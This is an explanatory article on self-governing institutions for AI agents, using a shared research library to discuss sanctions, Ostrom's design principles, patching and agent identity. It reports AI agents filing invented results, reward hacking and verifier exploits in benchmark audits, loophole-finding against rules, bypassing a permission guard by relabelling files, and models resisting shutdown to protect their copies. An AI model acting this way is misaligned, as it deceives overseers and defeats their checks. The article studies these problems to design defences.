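# Self-governing institutions for AI agents: punishment, dispute settlement and rules the agents can change

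## What it means for AI agents to govern themselves

A self-governing institution for AI agents is a set of rules, roles and procedures in which the agents bound by the rules also help to enforce, interpret or change them. An AI agent is a system, usually running on a language model, that plans and acts through tools with little human intervention. When many agents share data, tools or a market, some break the rules, and developers usually respond by closing the loophole. The proposal to give agents institutions as well draws on older work in political science, on how farmers and herders manage shared land and water, and in computer science, on societies of software agents.

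Suppose 100 agents share a library of results about battery materials. They belong to six companies and two universities. Each of these is an operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent and answers for it. Before an agent simulates a material, it searches the library in case another agent has already done the work. After a simulation, it files an entry with the settings, the result and a log of the run. Each entry earns its author time on a shared computing cluster. The 100 agents form an agent collective because they interact repeatedly and share resources and records. After a few weeks, some of them start to file results of simulations they never ran, because an invented entry earns as much cluster time as a real one.

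A developer who notices this can patch the library, which means changing software, a test or a prompt so that one known exploit no longer works. The obvious patch is to reject any entry without a log. The cheating agents then attach logs from old simulations, the developer adds a check for duplicates, and the agents alter a few digits in each log. Each patch stops only the trick that prompted it, so the developer is in an exploit-patch cycle in which the agents find each new exploit before the developer blocks it.

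An institution would penalize the false entry itself, however the agent produced it. The rule might forbid agents to file results they did not obtain. Some of the agents act as monitors and re-run a sample of entries on the cluster. If a re-run does not reproduce the result, the agent that filed it can contest the finding before a panel of other agents. If the panel rules against it, the agent loses a day of cluster time for a first offence and more for later ones. This is a sanction, meaning a loss or restriction that an agent incurs because it broke a rule. If the penalties are too harsh on honest mistakes, the members can vote to change them. However, re-runs use up cluster time, and monitors can make mistakes or lie.

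The temptation in the library has a standard form. In 2012 Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, described it with the linear public good game, in which each of $n$ agents has one unit of resource and contributes a share $r_i$ of it to a common pot. Agent $i$ receives

$$u_i = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j + \beta(1-r_i), \qquad \alpha > \beta, \quad \frac{\alpha}{n} < \beta$$

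The first term is the agent's equal share of what the pot yields, and the second is the value of what it kept. Suppose the resource is the effort of running real simulations, with $n = 100$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. If all the agents contribute fully, each receives 2. An agent that contributes nothing while the other 99 contribute fully receives 2.98. If every agent therefore contributes nothing, each receives 1.

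### Preventing a breach and answering it

A system can make a forbidden act impossible, which is called regimentation, or it can let agents break the rule and then face the consequences, which is called enforcement. In *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) call the second approach regulated enforcement and point out that regimentation may limit the agents' autonomy. In the library, the filter for missing logs would also lock out an honest agent whose simulation program keeps no log.

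Regimentation works where software can recognise a breach when an agent attempts it. A server can refuse a request for more cluster time than an agent has earned, but it cannot refuse a false number, because nobody can tell the number is false until someone uses cluster time to repeat the simulation. Enforcement can deal with such cases, but only later, perhaps after twenty other agents have built on the bad result. Prevention is better for damage that nobody can undo, such as deleting the library. An institution can regiment some acts and punish others. Many patches are small instances of regimentation.

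Enforcement also needs a rule that states a consequence. *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, divides institutional statements into five possible parts: the attributes of those to whom the statement applies, a deontic (may, must or must not), an aim, the conditions, and an "or else". "Agents in the library file results that they obtained themselves" is a shared strategy. Adding "must" makes it a norm, and then adding "or else they lose a day of cluster time" makes it a rule. Crawford and Ostrom added that the "or else" is an empty threat unless a further rule or norm makes somebody responsible for imposing the penalty.

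*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) had already set a similar standard. It treats an institution as a set of working rules, which are the rules people actually use, monitor and enforce, and which may differ a good deal from the formal law. By that standard, if the library's terms of use forbid invented results but the agents have learned that nobody checks, the ban is not yet a working rule.

In the programming language that Yan and colleagues designed, the "or else" is coded separately from the norm it enforces, so the same breach can have different consequences in different circumstances. In their example, an agent named alice has three seconds to bring about a certain state. If alice fails and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine. A second norm then gives another agent, bob, two seconds to collect the fine. If bob neglects this, the program creates a further sanction,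 bob's removal from the system. The program obliges nobody to carry out that removal, and every system of enforcement has to deal with this kind of gap somewhere.

### Ostrom's principles and levels of rules

Ostrom wanted to know how people who share a resource come to do this enforcement themselves. She studied common-pool resources, which are hard to keep people out of and which each user depletes for the rest. Her long-lived cases included mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Their rules had little in common. In Alicante, where a dam has stored water since 1594, irrigators know roughly how much water there is and buy it at a Sunday auction. In nearby systems without storage, the water is tied to the land and irrigators take turns using it. Ostrom therefore looked for more general features that the institutions shared, and arrived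 at eight design principles. In the library, the common-pool resource is cluster time, since reading entries doesn't deplete them.

1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users. The library keeps a register of the 100 agents, and only they can draw on the cluster.
2. Rules that fit local conditions and relate what users take to what they provide. Agents with many sound entries get more cluster time, and all shares shrink when the cluster is busy.
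3. A say for most of those affected in changing the everyday rules. The agents vote on how many entries to re-run.
4. Monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users. Ten of the agents take a turn each week at re-running other agents' simulations.
5. Graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the gravity or repetition of the breach. A first false entry costs a day of cluster time and a fifth costs the agent its membership.
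6. Quick and cheap ways to settle conflicts. A panel of three agents looks at a contested re-run on the same day.
7. Outside authorities that do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions. The operators let the agents' rules stand.
8. Nested layers, where the resource is part of a larger system. Agents of the same operator sort out their own quarrels, and only those between operators reach the whole library.

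Ostrom considered monitoring and sanctions the central problem. In these communities the users did both themselves, although theory predicted that each would leave the trouble and expense to the others, and the first penalties were surprisingly low. To explain this, she drew on Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, who comply as long as they believe that others do too and that the common purpose is being met. Coercion sustains that belief. A small fine may therefore work largely by showing onlookers that cheats get caught and that complying is not foolish. Whether software agents respond to fines in this way is a separate empirical question.

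Ostrom called her list speculative and would not claim that the principles were necessary conditions. Failed commons usually lack these features, according to *Ostrom Design Principles*, a short summary from Indiana University's Ostrom Workshop. But Ostrom had selected the successful commons for their longevity, and the people in them had other advantages. They farmed the same plots year after year, expected their grandchildren to do the same, and did not differ greatly in wealth or skills. By contrast, an operator can replace an AI agent overnight or start forty copies of it. The seventh principle is also hard to apply to agents, because the outside authorities in the library are the people responsible for what the agents do.

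The third principle leaves open which rules the users can change. Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily conduct, such as the rule that an agent loses a day of cluster time for a first false entry. Collective-choice rules govern how the users or their officials make and change operational rules, for instance by a vote of two-thirds of the agents. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in that process and how the collective-choice rules are made. In the library, the operators might reserve the power to decide which agents have a vote. Rules at one level are changed under rules at the next deeper level, which stay fixed during the change. Deeper rules are usually harder to change, which keeps expectations stable. People with no authority to organise themselves live in what Ostrom called a "single-tier world", where they can look for the best strategy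 under the existing rules but cannot change those rules.

### From social laws to coded institutions

Computer scientists started with agents that obeyed. In the 1990s Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied social laws, restrictions that a designer fixes in advance so that agents can pursue their own goals without getting in each other's way. Traffic rules for mobile robots are an example. Work on normative multi-agent systems relaxed the assumption of obedience. Agents in these systems are meant to represent obligations, permissions and prohibitions explicitly and decide whether to comply. But when Yan and colleagues reviewed designs based on beliefs, desires and intentions, a common way of building such agents, they found that most still regimented the norms, making violations impossible, and few dealt explicitly with sanctions.

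Designers of electronic institutions focus more on the setting where agents interact. Marc Esteva and colleagues built a language for specifying an open system's roles and permitted interactions, and separate software for running the system. An open system admits agents from different makers, so its designer cannot rely on how they work internally.

Pitt and colleagues connected this line of work to Ostrom's. They wrote her first six principles in the Event Calculus, a logic in which events start and end the periods during which a fact holds. A central idea in their version is institutionalised power, the capacity of an agent in a certain role to change an institutional fact by performing a certain act. Any agent in the library can send the message "agent 47 is suspended". The message suspends agent 47 only if the sender occupies the role that carries the power to do so. Power also differs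 from permission: in the formalisation, a gatekeeper may have the power to expel any member but have permission to use it only against members whose offences have reached a set level. In simplified notation, the condition for requesting a share of the resource reads

$$\text{power}(A, \text{request}) \leftarrow \text{member}(A) \wedge \text{requested}(A) = 0 \wedge \text{sanction}(A) = 0$$

An agent can make a valid request if it is a member, has not yet made one in this round and is not under sanction. A sanctioned agent can still send requests, but they have no effect. It can also still physically take from the pool without asking, so the scheme relies on enforcement.

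To see whether such an institution would last, Pitt and colleagues re-coded the axioms in C++, rather than running the logic itself, and simulated 100 members and 20 outsiders sharing a pool of at most 10,000 units. The pool refilled at a rate that changed every 50 steps. Half of the outsiders took from it illicitly. In some experiments, half of the members also took up to 20% more than their allocation, and some members took the wrong amount by mistake. Under graduated sanctions, a reported member lost the right to make requests for 5 steps, then 10, then 15, and was then expelled. Without them, a member was expelled after its first reported offence. For each set of principles, the table gives the outcomes of 100 runs of up to 500 steps and the total amount the agents obtained. The theoretical maximum was about 2,002 thousand units.

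| Members | Principles in force | Outcome | Units obtained (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | 1 | Every pool empty after about 140 steps | 597 |
| All comply | 1–2 | A fifth of the runs last more than twice as long | 780 |
| All comply | 1–3 | Every run reaches the end | 1,993 |
| Half overdraw, some err | 1–3 | Four-fifths of the pools empty before step 140 | 765 |
| Half overdraw, some err | 1–4 | Few pools empty, but far more than 50 members expelled | 1,000 |
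| Half overdraw, some err | 1–5 | No pool empties | 1,537 |
| Half overdraw, some err | 1–6 | Very few pools empty, more members remain | 1,581 |

Monitoring with expulsion for a first offence saved the resource but emptied the institution, because it also expelled members who had only made a mistake. Graduated sanctions kept most of those members in and gave deliberate offenders a chance to reform. Appeals kept in even more members, but some guilty members won their appeals and then had less reason to change, which may be why a few pools were depleted again.

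Adding the third principle raised the result from 780,000 to 1,993,000 units, but much of that gain may come from faster responses. Without the principle, an outside official chose how to share out the resource, using the same procedure as the members but only once every 50 steps, while the members voted at every step. An official who reviewed the method at every step might have done just as well.

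Pitt and colleagues concluded that Ostrom's principles are "necessary and sufficient" for enduring institutions of this kind. Their own further experiments make that hard to accept as stated. Each check on a member used 50 units from the pool. When all the members complied, checking a tenth of them at every step emptied every pool before step 150, and the agents obtained 405 thousand units, against 1,987 thousand with no monitoring of members. When half of the members overdrew (this time without accidental errors), the same intensity of checking raised the total from 606 to 1,306 thousand. Whether monitoring helps therefore depends on how the members behave, and adopting all the principles without knowing this is risky.

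Other simplifications also made it easier for the simulated institution to succeed. Members gave up nothing to vote, and the monitor never misreported. The seventh principle held only because the program contained no outside authority, and the eighth was absent. The members followed simple scripts for overdrawing, voting and reforming, with no language model involved, so none of them looked for ways around the rules.

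### Three degrees of self-government

Language-model agents have renewed interest in self-governance. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that agents that behave well individually can still end up colluding when they interact. They propose steering agents with a governance graph, a public map of permitted states, transitions and sanctions. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats Ostrom's principles as ways of altering the incentives of people and AI agents inside firms. Such proposals give agents different roles, so it helps to sort them by whether the agents obey the rules, enforce them or change them.

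At the lowest degree of self-government, the agents obey fixed rules. The operators write the rules of the library, their staff or software look for false entries and impose the penalties, and an agent decides only whether to comply. Social laws belong to this degree. Strictly speaking, somebody else governs the agents, although this arrangement can be thorough and may be all that a small collective needs.

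At the next degree, the agents enforce rules that people wrote. They re-run each other's simulations, report false entries, sit on the panels that hear disputes, and impose sanctions. How much of this they do varies. Yan and colleagues describe a model that divides sanctioning into four capabilities: detecting a regulated act, judging it and choosing a sanction, carrying out the sanction, and checking whether it worked. An agent might be able to detect a regulated act without having any of the other capabilities.

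At the highest degree, the agents change the rules. In the same model, a fifth capability, the legislator, revises norms and sanctions based on how earlier ones turned out. Ostrom's levels matter here too, because an agent collective may be able to change some rules but not others. In the simulation by Pitt and colleagues, members could replace the allocation method at every step, but they could not change the scale of sanctions or who held the leading role.

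Moving up the scale lets the institution adapt faster but makes it depend more on the agents' good conduct. An agent whose only role is to obey can do harm by making false entries. An agent that enforces the rules can also cover for a friend or accuse a rival. Once agents can change the rules, a majority that benefits from a breach can vote to allow it. For example, if one company runs 60 of the 100 agents and profits from volume, its agents could abolish the re-runs by simple majority. This would break no rule of the library unless the constitutional rules barred voters from abolishing them.

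## Why patching may not be enough

An institution that agents help to run can fail in the ways just described, so a developer needs a reason to want one. The usual reason is that patches alone leave the collective exposed. The argument has four premises:

1. No specification covers every case. Some conduct will satisfy any set of rules, tests or filters and still defeat its purpose.
2. Agents search for these gaps faster than people close them.
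3. A discovery spreads through shared records, so one agent's find soon serves many.
4. Each patch covers only the exploits its developer knows about.

If all of this is true, a collective that relies on patches will be open to some exploit much of the time, and it needs a way to respond to breaches that doesn't depend on which exploit caused them.

Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Researchers mainly study it in benchmarks, sets of test tasks in which a program called a verifier checks the agent's work. The library's filter for missing logs is a simple verifier, and an invented entry that gets past it is a reward hack. Benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for a collective because the agents in them mostly work alone. In several of the studies below, researchers also instructed the agents to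 cheat, so those results show what agents can exploit, which may be much more than they would exploit unprompted.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that written agreements leave gaps. An ideal contract would state what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation, but the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, or expect a court to fill it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied this to reward functions, the formulas that assign a value to what an AI system does. Their designers face much the same limits. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system circled the targets that gave points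 and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't mention vases. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases either will walk around it, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose work or feel ashamed if she breaks it. In effect, her contract has an unwritten term about vases. Courts and social norms also adapt that term to circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. A robot patched with a ban on touching vases would get this case wrong.

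Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjectured that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need normative resources from outside the reward function. Their conjecture supports only part of the case for self-governing institutions, because they had the norms of human communities in mind and left open whether robots also need legal institutions of their own. They wanted AI systems to learn to predict what people would condemn. They also thought penalties such as damages or exclusion would be hard to carry over to AI, and suggested building in a counterpart to the guilt people feel when they imagine being criticised.

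Economists have also shown that people with several tasks shift their effort to the ones that are measured. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI alignment. In the library, agents earn cluster time for each entry, so they have little reason to write useful notes on failed simulations. A patch that checks entries more strictly does not improve the notes and may draw even more effort away from them.

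Recent audits found gaps in many verifiers, though the number depended on the audit method. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models could not see the verifiers' code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A later paper that shares several authors, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), gives the figure as 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks in total. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular benchmarks with an agent that could read the benchmarks' code. It built exploits that earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

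### How agents find exploits and pass them on

Models also find loopholes when nobody asks them to. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with the later amendments removed. A language model proposed strategies, a simulator scored the outcomes, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to favor strategies that scored well. After each round, the system turned every successful loophole into a written patch that the model had to obey from then on. On the real regulations, the model rediscovered loopholes that matched 61% of the historical amendments.

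In an environment built on American drug-patent law, the first loopholes the model found followed the order of the actual reforms. It exploited a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted a decade later, in 2013, and then practices that Congress has so far only debated restricting. This comparison may overstate the model's ability, however, because it could have learned about these loopholes from its training data.

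Agents can take a while to find an exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row. They could remember earlier games and had a hidden way to obtain the solution. Three of the five models cheated, often only after several games, and once a model had cheated, it almost always did so again. The other two never cheated in this setting. Neither experiment shows whether people patch exploits more slowly than agents find them, since that depends on how closely people watch and how hard the repair is. Zhong and colleagues describe the usual response to a hacked benchmark as "manual and reactive": somebody discovers the exploit, removes the submission, patches that verifier and moves on.

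A shared record can affect many agents the way memory affected the Wordle players. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies coding agents that receive the team's past submissions, with the grader's result for each, before every new task. If one agent games the grader, such a record shows the others how it did so and that it worked. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, reports on a Google DeepMind study of 100 mathematics agents in which rule-breaking spread and some agents objected but had no way to punish it.

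Repairs also spread through shared records. Zhong and colleagues let models repairing different tasks exchange patches through a common store. The final verifier for one task consisted entirely of code from work on 13 other tasks. Sharing therefore helps whichever side reads and reuses the record faster, and a developer can shift that advantage by delaying new entries until someone has checked them.

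### What happens after a repair

Wang and colleagues patched the benchmarks they had broken, then ran their audit again. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working, but the new audit found others, and only four of the patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The benchmarks that were hard to repair had risky designs, such as running the agent and the program that grades it in the same process. Wang and colleagues argue that developers have to undo design choices like this, because no patch to the code will fix them.

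Liu and colleagues extended five of their simulated rule systems from 10 rounds to 100. The model usually reached its best scores early but kept finding loopholes until the end. Many patches banned the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, so later strategies complied with the new wording and worked in the same way. A language model wrote the patches, and experienced regulators might write better ones. The environments were also simplified, and a language model judged which loopholes matched.

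Results from automated repair are more favourable to patching. Zeng and colleagues used a loop in which one model attacks a verifier whose code it can see and another writes a patch. The loop accepts the patch only if known honest solutions still pass, a fresh attempt at the task succeeds, and a reviewer finds that the patch preserves the task's meaning. GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, repaired the verifiers for 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The stronger Claude Opus 5 then attacked the repaired verifiers. The table shows the results as percentages of attempts.

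| State of the verifier | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed, code hidden | Attacks that succeed, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds of repair | 92.8 | 18.3 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 72.9 |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5 | 12.7 | 67.0 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

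Separating the verifier from the agent, a design change, produced the largest gain against attackers who could not see the code, while the last ten rounds of repair achieved little against them. Each stage of repair helped against attackers who could see the code, but almost two-thirds of their attacks still succeeded at the end. Agents that share a library for months may learn how its checks work, so they probably fall somewhere between these two kinds of attacker.

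Like the library's filter for missing logs, a patch can shut out honest agents. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without its checks on new patches, the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2%.

### A model of exposure time

A small model shows how much the speed of repair matters. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. Suppose that after each repair the agents need $F$ minutes on average to find the next flaw, and that developers then need $T$ minutes to notice and patch it. Each cycle lasts $F+T$ minutes, and the system is open for $T$ of them, so the share of time it is open is

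$$\frac{T}{F+T}$$

Let $F$ be 60 minutes. If a patch takes 24 hours, the system is open for 1,440 of every 1,500 minutes, or 96% of the time. If a patch takes 10 minutes, the system is open 14% of the time. To keep it open less than 5% of the time, developers would have to notice and close each flaw in about three minutes.

Narrow patches make this worse. Suppose a patch stops the exploit with probability $p$, and otherwise the agents get around it at once. Developers then need $1/p$ patches per flaw on average, and the share of time with an open flaw becomes $T/(pF+T)$. If agents take 60 minutes to find a flaw and each patch takes ten minutes, patches that work half the time raise this share from 14% to 25%. A larger collective that finds flaws in 30 minutes would raise it by the same amount, even if every patch worked.

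The model counts an hour in which one agent uses a flaw the same as an hour in which all 100 do, so it leaves out the harm that comes from shared records. It also assumes there is always another flaw to find.

### Where the argument fails

That last assumption may be false. If the library has only 20 flaws, each open for 24 hours before a patch closes it, the agents can exploit it for 20 days in total and never again. If each flaw is patched within ten minutes, the total is at most 3 hours and 20 minutes. Some systems seem to run out of flaws. Wang and colleagues repeated their cycle of audit and repair on four well-designed benchmarks, and after at most three rounds the audit could no longer break two of them, OSWorld and WebArena.

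But it is hard to know whether any flaws remain. On KernelBench, a benchmark that rewards fast programs for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues cut the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to zero. On Terminal Bench, whose tasks are more varied, the same method reduced it only from 50% to 39%. Zeng and colleagues later hardened 53 KernelBench tasks with their own version of the loop. Claude Opus 5 then failed in every attack when the code was hidden but succeeded in 81% of attempts when it was visible. A success rate of zero may therefore mean only that one kind of attacker found no flaw. A working library also changes, and every new feature can introduce flaws.

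Some checks stop a whole class of exploits, including those nobody has thought of, so the claim that a patch covers only known exploits is also too strong. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in a simulated office in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*. An agent at one organisation, Alpha, holds a confidential file and can pass the task to a specialist at Alpha or at another organisation, Beta. Using Beta's specialist brings a higher payoff, but the file may go there only with approval or after an authorised removal of the sensitive content. X compared six arrangements in 384 runs each. In this experiment, a guard is software that blocks forbidden actions.

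| Arrangement | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief rule in the prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule and the file's original permission in the prompt | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 367 |

All 22 violations under the weaker guard happened in scenarios where an ordinary step, such as relabelling a file, changed the file's current permission to "allowed" while the original ban still stood. That guard relied on the current permission, which the agent could alter. The better guard checked the original permission, which only approvals and authorised removals could change. Relabelling can't get around that check, so the guard doesn't need a patch for each new variant.

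No violations occurred under either the detailed prompt or the better guard. With the prompt, the agents never tried a forbidden transfer. With the guard, they tried in 51 runs, but the guard blocked every attempt, and in 44 of those runs the agent went on to finish the task by a permitted route. A prompt works only if the agent is willing to follow it, and prompt-only prohibitions failed in an experiment on market collusion, described in the section on sanctions by a common authority.

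X's results are limited in scope. Only one agent made decisions in each run, and X deliberately built the relabelling flaw into the scenarios. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 violations. Zero violations in 384 runs is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. This kind of check also works only if there is a reliable record of the relevant fact, and the library has no reliable record of whether an entry is true.

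Developers can also close gaps much faster than the argument assumes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), stricter boundaries around the evaluation and tighter file access, among other measures, cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while agents completed as many tasks as before. In the loops that Zhong, Zeng and their colleagues built, language models write the patches, so that step no longer depends on how fast people work. Such loops can also run before a system opens, which removes the easy flaws and makes the next one harder to find. If agents needed ten hours instead of one to find a flaw, a ten-minute patch would leave the system exploitable less than 2% of the time. But $T$ includes the time it takes to notice an exploit. If a false entry looks like any other, it may go unnoticed for weeks, and writing patches quickly doesn't shorten that delay.

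The most serious objection is that an institution's rules have gaps too. The rule systems that Liu and colleagues simulated were institutions, with penalties and amendments, and the model got around them. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole the model found, but it still found most of the historical ones. In the library, penalizing agents for results that a re-run cannot reproduce would give them a reason to describe their settings too vaguely for anyone to attempt one. Agents that can amend the rules may also game the amendment procedure.

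Publishing a rule can also change behaviour in ways its makers did not intend. In a second experiment by X, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and no request could exceed 30. Agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise everyone's welfare asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 256 requests when the limit was hidden, and in 16 of 256 when it was visible. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the number of such requests to zero.

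An institution is therefore not necessarily more complete than a set of patches, but it can decide a case that nobody foresaw. A filter compares an entry with a fixed description, whereas a panel can consider whether the agent's conduct defeated the purpose of the rule, much as a court reads an unwritten term into the mover's contract. It is less certain that agents would do this well. When Liu and colleagues asked their model to judge the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

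### Combining patches with institutions

These objections weaken the case for replacing patches with institutions, but they leave room for using both. Liu and colleagues themselves recommend patches aimed at mechanisms together with audits of outcomes and independent review. The timing model can show why the two might work together. Let $a$ be the number of exploits per day while the system is open, and $d$ the damage from each. The expected damage per day is

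$$\frac{T}{F+T}\times a \times d$$

Faster patches reduce the first factor, and sanctions can reduce $a$ by making exploits less attractive while the flaw is still open. Suppose that $a$ is 100 false entries per day. The library then receives 96 false entries a day if patches take 24 hours, and about 14 if they take ten minutes. Sanctions that deter half of these entries prevent 48 a day in the first case and about seven in the second. Preventing seven false entries a day may not justify the cluster time that the monitors use.

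Patching and monitoring can also make each other more effective. Monitors who re-run entries may notice a new exploit before any developer does, which shortens $T$. A good filter stops the crude cases automatically, so the monitors can spend their cluster time on entries that look sound.

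## Establishing who broke a rule

Suppose one of the library's monitors re-runs an entry on how well a lithium compound conducts ions and gets half the recorded value. The agent that filed the entry may have invented the result. Before the library can take away anyone's cluster time as a penalty, it needs a record of what was filed, proof of which agent filed it, and the name of an operator who is responsible for that agent. If any of these is missing, the library will penalize nobody or the wrong party.

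### From the entry to the operator

The library has to keep the entry exactly as the agent filed it, because an agent that hears about the re-run might otherwise correct the figure and deny any wrongdoing. The reliability of a record also depends on who writes it. If the simulation was due to run on the shared cluster, the cluster's job list shows whether it ran, and the agent cannot edit that list. If the agent claims to have used its operator's computers, the library has only the log that the agent supplied, which the agent may have forged.

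The entry names agent 47 as its author, but any agent could type that name. A digital signature is better evidence. The author signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key. But the signature proves only that somebody used agent 47's key. Someone may have stolen the key, or agent 47 may have lent it to a helper agent that it started for this job.

A register then has to connect agent 47 to its operator. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding and compare it to the license plates that link cars to drivers. Somebody verifies the identity of the person or company, then links it to the agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it only when there is a reason to, such as a panel's finding that agent 47 cheated.

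Chan and colleagues want researchers to develop a set of shared systems that includes identity binding and agent IDs. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent with its own history, memory and tools. If agent 47 splits a job among ten helpers, the helpers' IDs could link them back to agent 47. A third party could also certify facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use, and revoke the certificate when those facts change. But certifiers can be careless. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

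Activity logs can help establish who broke a rule. For example, an auditor may need them to tell whether an outsider hijacked an agent with planted instructions. But Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use leaked logs to find agents worth targeting. In the library, a company's rivals could learn from a full log which materials the company is studying.

Even a perfect register does not settle what the operator owes. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider requiring every agent that makes a contract to be registered to a person or organisation that is liable for everything the agent does. They note that the law rarely holds people liable for acts they could not foresee or control, and an agent with very general instructions may do many such things. Their alternative is to give agents legal personhood, with assets that a court could seize. The library's operators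 could more simply agree, when they join, to lose cluster time for any false entry their agents file.

Hadfield and Koh also ask how long a bad record should last, and whether one accidental breach should exclude an agent forever. Lasting records let future partners avoid a cheat, but they can concentrate all the business in a few agents with long histories. Records that agents can falsify are a more serious problem. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Pei in which players can manipulate their records, and cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived.

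### What counts as the same agent

A court can usually assume that the person it sentences is the one who committed the offence, and that there is only one of them. Neither is certain with an AI agent, because its operator can copy it, split it into versions that develop separately, wipe its memory, give it a new model or run it under many names.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties an AI system's actions to a human who is responsible for them. "Thick" identification sorts AI systems into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit that chose to misbehave. They think the law needs both, because even a careful operator cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does.

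They illustrate thick identification with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this never deters her, so the twins have to count as two agents. If instead both twins are content as long as either gets her way, punishing one of them is still useless, and Anna may even confess to Betty's offences to keep Betty free. Twins who share their goals in this way have to count as one agent.

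Suppose agent 47 is one of forty copies that a company runs. If all forty are trying to maximise the company's total entries, suspending agent 47 achieves little because the other 39 can do its work. But if each copy serves a different scientist and competes with the others for cluster time, suspending all forty punishes 39 that did nothing wrong. The library may struggle to tell these cases apart, since copies with different goals can behave alike.

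There is a little evidence on whether models treat their copies as themselves. Palisade Research found that models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when a prompt said the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But Palisade's prompt also said the model would never run again, which may have been enough to increase resistance.

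Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which identified people own and AI systems run. It would hold its own money and computing power, and an AI system could act for it only with a secure digital certificate. An agent with other goals could waste these resources, so the systems in charge would have reason to share control only with agents that share their goals. A-corps that chose badly would go broke. They predict that, over time, each A-corp the law can punish would therefore come to match a group of AI systems with shared goals. The failures along the way might also hurt customers.

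Agents also change over time. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, base an agent's identity on a continuous line of identity data, memory and code, and treat its model and host computer as replaceable. They moved a working agent to another host and from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and its identity, memory and task numbers survived. They do not claim that it behaved the same afterwards. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes testing for behavioural drift by checking whether the agent differs from its earlier self by more than repeated runs of the earlier version differ from each other. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) points out that behavioural identity is separate from proof that two runs belong to the same party.

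The library needs both kinds of continuity, for different purposes. A suspension should stay in force after an agent gets a new model or has its memory wiped, because otherwise operators could cancel any penalty with a software change. A good record is useful mainly for predicting how an agent will behave, and it predicts less once the agent's behaviour has drifted, so monitors might check agent 47 more often after its model changes. They might do the same after a change of operator, because otherwise a company could buy a trusted agent and use its reputation to file false entries.

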